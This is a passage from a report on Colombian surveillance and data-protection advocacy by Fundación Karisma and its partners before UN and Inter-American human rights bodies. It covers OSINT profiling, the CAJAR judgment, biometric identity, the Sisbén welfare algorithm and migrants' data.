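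The state had received no complaints of blocked networks at protests since 2021, and several organisations confirmed they had recorded no new cases either. The jammer rules were still under discussion. In March 2024 MinTIC had published a draft resolution that would repeal the 2018 rule and amend the 2013 one, but still let security bodies use jammers under National Spectrum Agency procedures. Civil society groups repeated the objection that only a law can restrict fundamental rights. By July 2025 the ministry was preparing a bill on restricting internet access in public-security cases. A statute would resolve the objection about legal form, but the Commission pointed out that such restrictions must also be subject to judicial control. It rated recommendation 39 as partially met.

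The state gave conflicting answers about cyber-patrolling. It accepted that officials who class posts as true or false may violate the Constitution. But it also described round-the-clock "cyber-patrols" and said that the police and prosecutors open criminal investigations over posts that manipulate public opinion with false content. The police have to decide what is false to identify such posts. The state said the patrols were limited in time, necessary and supervised, but reported no concrete step to stop officials from labelling posts as true or false. The Commission still rated recommendation 40 as partially met, which seems generous.

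Karisma's answer turned to open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available information. Karisma reported that the armed forces' general command had an "OSINT project" to strengthen military intelligence, and feared that agencies were using OSINT software to gather evidence against protesters. The state described tools that went beyond social media and could look up criminal records, health-insurance membership and scores in Sisbén, the system that ranks households by need for social assistance. The Commission asked Colombia for rules to protect human rights in the use of OSINT. The Human Rights Committee had also commented on social media monitoring in 2023.

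### The lawyers' collective and its files

Karisma's other major contribution in the Inter-American system concerned older abuses, including those of the DAS. The Colombian state had been surveilling members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CAJAR), a Colombian human rights organisation, since at least 1999. CAJAR and CEJIL petitioned the Commission in April 2001. The Commission referred the case to the Inter-American Court in July 2020, accusing Colombia of spying arbitrarily on the lawyers and passing information about them to paramilitaries, while senior officials publicly linked them to the guerrillas.

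Colombia raised several procedural objections, including claims that the Commission had applied deadlines unequally and that the victims had not exhausted domestic remedies on freedom of expression. On the substance, it relied on the Intelligence Law. At a hearing in May 2022, Colombia argued that the law "clearly and precisely establishes the specific circumstances" in which agencies may act, and that it contains safeguards at several levels.

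Article 19, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International disputed this defence in their amicus brief. A human rights law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, represented them. The four organisations argued that the agencies had kept spying on CAJAR after 2013 and that the law enabled them to do so. As evidence of continuing abuse, they cited 2020 reports in the magazine *Semana* on the army's wiretapping and "secret folders".

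The brief repeated some criticisms of the Intelligence Law that Karisma had already made at the UN. The organisations added that the law does not properly limit who can be watched or for how long, and that it lets agencies keep data for too long. People whom the agencies had watched were not notified and could not have their files corrected or erased. The organisations asked the Inter-American Court to require a judge's authorisation before surveillance begins, independent oversight, and public access to information about surveillance practices, and to declare mass surveillance incompatible with human rights. They based many of these standards on European judgments, which deal with bulk interception and data retention in detail.

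On 18 October 2023, the Inter-American Court held Colombia responsible for arbitrary intelligence work against the victims from the 1990s until at least 2005 (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, *Resumen oficial emitido por la Corte Interamericana*). It also found that intelligence activities had continued under the 2013 law. Ortegón Osorio (2024), a member of CAJAR and so an interested party, counts at least five governments over 30 years.

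The brief overlaps considerably with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” Vs. Colombia* (2023). The judges required intelligence work to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate. They also set out how states must control and supervise this work, examined the Intelligence Law, and ordered Colombia to change it. But the judgment has no separate section on mass surveillance or on sending data to foreign agencies, both of which the organisations had raised.

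The judges developed a right to "informational self-determination", which covers access to and control over personal data in intelligence archives. Sur's *CAJAR vs. Colombia* explains that the state can restrict this right, but must justify secrecy by the specific content of a document, not merely by its presence in an intelligence archive. The judges also recognised an autonomous right to defend human rights.

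It is unclear whether the judgment cites the brief. The Inter-American Court usually lists the amicus briefs it has received, so a mention might show only that the court received this one. The overlap between the brief and the judgment doesn't prove influence either. The Commission had already complained that the victims lacked a remedy for gaining access to their intelligence files, and the state had made the Intelligence Law central to its defence, so the judges would have had to address both subjects even without the brief.

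Sur counts 16 reparation orders in the judgment. Colombia must purge the intelligence archives and give the victims access to their files. It must also amend the Intelligence Law and Decree 2149 of 2017, create a legal mechanism for access to intelligence files, and revise the agencies' manuals. These orders go well beyond the Human Rights Committee's 2016 recommendations, which did not require a change to the law.

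In October 2024 the Inter-American Court issued a second judgment to interpret the first and correct errors in it (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2024). Work on a reform, in which Karisma took part, was under way in Colombia that year. On 28 August 2025 the Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official journal of Congress, published a bill to amend the Intelligence Law. The bill's stated aim was to strengthen control and supervision of the agencies, only part of what the Court had ordered.

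Congress must pass a statutory law within a single legislative year, so the bill had to pass both chambers by June 2026 or lapse. It is unclear whether the bill passed, or how far Colombia had complied with the other orders on intelligence by late 2026.

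## 2022 to 2026: biometrics, welfare data and online monitoring before the UN

Databases such as the national phone registry had been a side issue in Fundación Karisma's early UN submissions. Such databases became more prominent before the Human Rights Committee's 2023 review, when Karisma and Privacy International suggested three subjects for the list of issues. The first, the surveillance of human rights defenders, came from the earlier campaign. The two new subjects were the state's use of data on people who received social benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic, and biometric identity systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or irises.

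The new subjects affect far more people. Intelligence agencies choose their targets, at least in principle. But every adult Colombian needs an identity card, and poor households have to answer the state's questions to get help, so it is hard for them to refuse to give their data.

### Eighteen recommendations

In April 2023 the two organisations and Dejusticia presented this wider agenda to other governments in their stakeholder submission for the UPR. It had seven parts and 18 recommendations, up from ten in 2017. In the first recommendation, they repeated the earlier call to revise the surveillance laws. Most of the others were also for new rules, safeguards or transparency, and only two were for the state to stop collecting data.

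The English version, *Stakeholder Submission* (2023) by Dejusticia, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International, came out in September, two months before the review. In the footnotes, the organisations pointed out that besides surveillance, the 2018 recommendations had neglected digital identity, Sisbén and the right to protest.

### Public posts and military profiles

The part on surveillance dealt mainly with open-source intelligence (OSINT). The army's "secret folders", which *Semana* exposed in 2020, held personal information on more than 130 people. The security forces had used OSINT tools to profile journalists, political opponents and human rights defenders. In February 2023, leaked e-mails showed that the armed forces' general command wanted more tools for finding threats on social media and had negotiated with the surveillance company Mollitiam Industries. The Attorney General's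 Office and the police had also bought OSINT tools.

According to the submission, the armed forces do not assess how these tools affect human rights, because they assume that everything on the internet is public. That assumption is reasonable for a single post meant for everyone, but much less convincing for the folders, because an officer who gathers a person's scattered posts into one file creates a record that nobody published. Dejusticia, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International argued that the army had no legitimate reason to compile such files, and that choosing people for their politics, journalism or human rights work was discriminatory.

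They also argued that in some cases no law clearly allowed the agencies to monitor the internet. The agencies had only purchase contracts, which they justified by the need to respond to social unrest or to the "internal enemy". This argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on how the tools work, and the agencies had published nothing about how they work.

The English translation of the submission by Dejusticia, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International overstates one point. In the Spanish text they filed with the UN, the organisations wrote that intelligence agencies had monitored social media without any control. The translation uses the phrase "mass, warrantless surveillance", which implies that the agencies needed a warrant, but the organisations cited no rule that requires one for reading public posts.

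### The facial database

Since 2021, Colombia's National Civil Registry has been introducing a digital identity card that includes a biometric record of the holder's face. All Colombians must get an identity card when they reach adulthood, so they cannot legally stay out of the database.

The organisations warned that the state could use it for both authentication and recognition without a person's express consent. Authentication compares a face with one record to confirm a claimed identity, while recognition searches many records for an unknown face and could allow street cameras to be used to identify passers-by.

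The organisations wrote that Bucaramanga and Medellín were preparing or running pilots of cameras with real-time facial recognition, and that the pilots relied on the registry's database. This is the most serious claim in this part of the submission and the least well supported. They cited only two newspaper articles about the cameras, though they cited a contract between the registry and the company Idemia as evidence about the card.

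They also objected that the registry had designed and introduced the card without any democratic debate. They asked Colombia to regulate the use of the registry's data to prevent mass surveillance. They wanted human rights impact assessments and public deliberation before the state put biometrics into identity documents, though the card was already in use.

### Sisbén's secret algorithm

The fourth version of Sisbén, introduced in April 2021, uses an algorithm to rank people by income. The state keeps the code secret, saying this protects its finances. It presumably fears that households would change their answers if they knew the formula. Any means test has this problem, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the ranking. The state could let independent auditors examine the code in confidence, though the organisations did not discuss this option.

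The organisations described how an error can cost a family its benefits:

1. The household answers a survey.
2. The National Planning Department, which runs the database, checks the answers against data from 36 public and private entities.
3. If the records disagree, programmes may suspend or expel the person, who can lose access to health care or education as a result.
4. The person cannot find out which data conflict, and has no adequate way to correct them without putting those rights at risk.

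The number 36 comes from an unpublished paper by Karisma and the researcher Joan López Solano, which readers had to request. The organisations gave no figure for how many people had lost benefits because of faulty data, so a delegation could not tell from the submission whether this was rare or common.

The government had also made Sisbén data available to financial companies, which used them to develop credit products for poor households. The organisations called this a violation of data protection rights because people had not explicitly consented. However, they did not call for an end to the practice in any of their 18 recommendations. On Sisbén, they asked only for transparency and clear ways to update or correct personal data, which they also requested for the Universal Income Registry, another system for distributing assistance.

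### Venezuelan migrants

In 2021 Colombia created a ten-year temporary protection status for Venezuelans. More than two and a half million people had obtained it by 2023, according to another submission that OHCHR summarised. Applicants for the permit must answer a long socioeconomic survey and give their fingerprints, a facial image and iris scans.

Dejusticia, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International acknowledged that the scheme was important but called collecting this much data disproportionate and discriminatory, because Colombia applies a different standard to its own citizens. Migrants cannot meaningfully refuse, since their legal status depends on it. The state set up the databases without first assessing their effect on human rights. It also had no rules on what officials may use the data for, how long they may keep it or how they must protect it. The organisations asked Colombia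 to stop the disproportionate collection and to write these rules.

Banks, health insurers and pension funds often turned away migrants who had handed over all these data to get the permit, because they wrongly believed it was not valid identification. Migrants without the permit had trouble enrolling in school, as many schools reportedly demanded regular migration status although the law does not require it.

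### Health apps and online violence against women

On health, the organisations' main example was CoronApp, a Covid-19 app that the government released without explaining how it worked. Researchers later found that various public and private entities had access to its database. The organisations asked the state to stop collecting data through pandemic apps and not to use the data it already had for other purposes. They were also worried about a 2022 plan to expand electronic health records and telemedicine, especially for people living with HIV, migrants, women and girls, though they did not describe any harm the plan had caused.

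The part on online violence dealt with a gap in Law 1257 of 2008, under which only family commissioners and certain criminal judges can order protective measures. A journalist whom strangers harass online may have no authority to ask for protection if the harassment is neither domestic nor clearly criminal. The Constitutional Court had recognised this gap in ruling T-280 of 2022, when it asked Congress to legislate and allowed women to bring a *tutela* in the meantime. The organisations also asked for a law, provided it respected freedom of expression and privacy.

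The organisations also argued that Colombia had kept neither of its earlier promises to combat violence against women and increase women's participation in politics, both of which states had recommended in 2018. The organisations had no such recommendations to cite on biometrics or welfare data.

### What reached the other governments

OHCHR used the submission in five paragraphs of its summary but left out most of the submission's new material. The table's last column lists the closest recommendations in the UN Human Rights Council's report on the review.

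| Subject of the submission | In OHCHR's summary? | Closest recommendation from a state |
|---|---|---|
| OSINT and the surveillance laws | Yes | Lithuania: keep journalists safe, both physically and online |
| Digital identity card and facial database | No | None |
| Sisbén | No | None on data; China and Paraguay asked for stronger social protection |
| Migrants' biometric data | No | None |
| Migrants' access to work and school | Yes | Ecuador: promote migrants' inclusion; Sri Lanka: improve schooling and health care for migrants' children |
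| Health apps and records | No | None |
| Police violence at protests | Yes | Czechia: guarantee peaceful assembly and prevent unlawful force by the police |
| Internet outages and signal jammers | No | None |
| Online violence against women | Yes | Denmark and Luxembourg: update the law on violence against women |

OHCHR's choices follow no obvious rule. It may have included surveillance because four submissions raised it, but it cites only this submission on online violence against women. Sisbén would have fitted under the right to social security, where the summary has only one short paragraph, on pensions. Governments could still read the full submission online.

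Karisma had also signed the broad coalition's report, joint submission number 2. OHCHR drew on that report in more than 20 paragraphs, on subjects such as the peace agreement, prisons and drinking water, but not in the paragraph on privacy.

The UN Human Rights Council's report lists 231 recommendations, fewer than the at least 250 that Colombian groups had counted. None of them mentions privacy, surveillance, biometric data, Sisbén or internet outages. The result on surveillance was the same as in 2018, even though OHCHR had given the subject its own heading. The recommendations on violence against women do not mention the internet, although Denmark's refers to "invisible" forms of violence, which could include online abuse. Of the four subjects neglected in 2018, only protest now received specific recommendations from states.

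The government's delegation included people from the defence, interior and justice ministries and the Attorney General's Office. It did not include officials from the National Planning Department, the National Civil Registry or the technology ministry, who could have answered questions about the databases. The Government of Colombia's *National report* (2023) presents technology as a public benefit, describing new infrastructure for internet access in 1,108 municipal centres and digital tools that make public procurement more transparent.

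In February 2024 Colombia accepted 223 of the recommendations, including all those in the table, and noted the other eight, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Accepting the ones in the table committed it to little that was new, because most ask for more of something the government already said it was doing. It only noted Spain's recommendation to demilitarise the police and consider moving them to the interior ministry, and Estonia's to decriminalise defamation. Both are specific requests that affect protest and expression.

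### The Human Rights Committee in July 2023

The Human Rights Committee had reviewed Colombia four months before the UPR session, and its review addressed surveillance. Privacy International filed a separate submission in June that covered changes in electoral law, the continued surveillance of human rights defenders and new open-source intelligence (OSINT) tactics, according to its *PI’s submission to the UN Human Rights Committee*.

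The UN Human Rights Committee questioned the government on 10 and 11 July and adopted its findings on 21 July. In paragraph 30 of its *Concluding observations on the eighth periodic report of Colombia* (2023), the Committee expressed concern about alleged illegal surveillance of human rights defenders and journalists, and criticised the "Integrated Cybersecurity Command" for monitoring social media during protests. This is probably the unified command post that the UPR submission held mainly responsible for labelling people's posts as false. The Committee regretted that Colombia had given it no information on these matters, and had expressed a similar regret in 2016 about the DAS investigations.

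Paragraph 31 asks Colombia to ensure that all surveillance, "including online surveillance", meets the test of legality, necessity and proportionality. It also calls for transparency in the collection and processing of personal data, effective independent oversight, and remedies for abuse.

The Committee's recommendations were somewhat broader and less precise than in 2016. The Committee no longer mentioned the Intelligence Law, the Police Code or the electromagnetic spectrum, so the government could more easily reply that its existing laws were adequate. But it now asked for independent oversight of personal data in general, whereas in 2016 it had recommended nothing specific on oversight. Litigants could apply the new recommendation to Sisbén or the facial database, although the Committee named neither.

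Privacy International presents the Committee's concerns about surveillance and social media as a result of its submission. The submission may well have helped, since it overlaps with the Committee's concerns on both points. But the Committee did not take up electoral law, and its members could have learned about the same labelling of posts from the Inter-American Commission, which had publicly criticised it two years earlier.

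In 2021, Karisma warned that the state might treat protesters as terrorists. Prosecutors later charged people with terrorism and criminal conspiracy after protests, and the UN Human Rights Committee also asked Colombia to review those cases.

The Committee asked Colombia to report by 27 July 2026 on impunity for abuses in the armed conflict, human trafficking, and the protection of human rights defenders. It did not select privacy for follow-up. The paragraph on defenders covers attacks and threats but not surveillance, so Colombia could answer it in full without discussing privacy. It is unclear whether Colombia met the deadline. The Committee will send its next questions in 2029 and hold the next review in 2031.

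### Special rapporteurs

Karisma had earlier approached special rapporteurs about freedom of expression, signal jammers and protest. In the 2021 joint statement with APC and five other organisations, it said that Colombia was restricting freedom of assembly online.

In 2024, Karisma and Privacy International sent a submission about Sisbén to Olivier De Schutter, the rapporteur on extreme poverty, before a visit to Colombia. In *End of mission statement*, De Schutter (2024) reported meeting eight ministries between 26 August and 4 September. According to Privacy International, De Schutter drew attention to Sisbén's effect on poverty and inequality, and urged that its classification should not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion. This matches the two organisations' complaint about suspensions. The final report, *Visit to Colombia* (De Schutter, 2025), went to the Human Rights Council's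 session of June and July 2025.

The partners also cited rapporteurs' reports to support their arguments. Their 2023 UPR submission cited the rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had warned that digital applications for welfare can discourage people from applying. They cited the rapporteur on racism when discussing migrants' biometrics. Privacy International had made submissions to the UN on both subjects in 2020 and 2021, so the rapporteurs' agreement with the partners may not be wholly independent.

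### Welfare data and intelligence

The 2023 submission treated Sisbén and OSINT as separate subjects. The state later told the Inter-American Commission that its OSINT tools could look up people's Sisbén scores. Officials investigating a family may therefore have access to information the family gave to qualify for assistance, which makes the lack of clear limits on both systems more serious.

The bills on intelligence and digital gender violence covered two other subjects in the submission. It is unclear whether Colombia had allowed outside scrutiny of Sisbén's algorithm or restricted the use of facial data and migrants' biometric data by late 2026.
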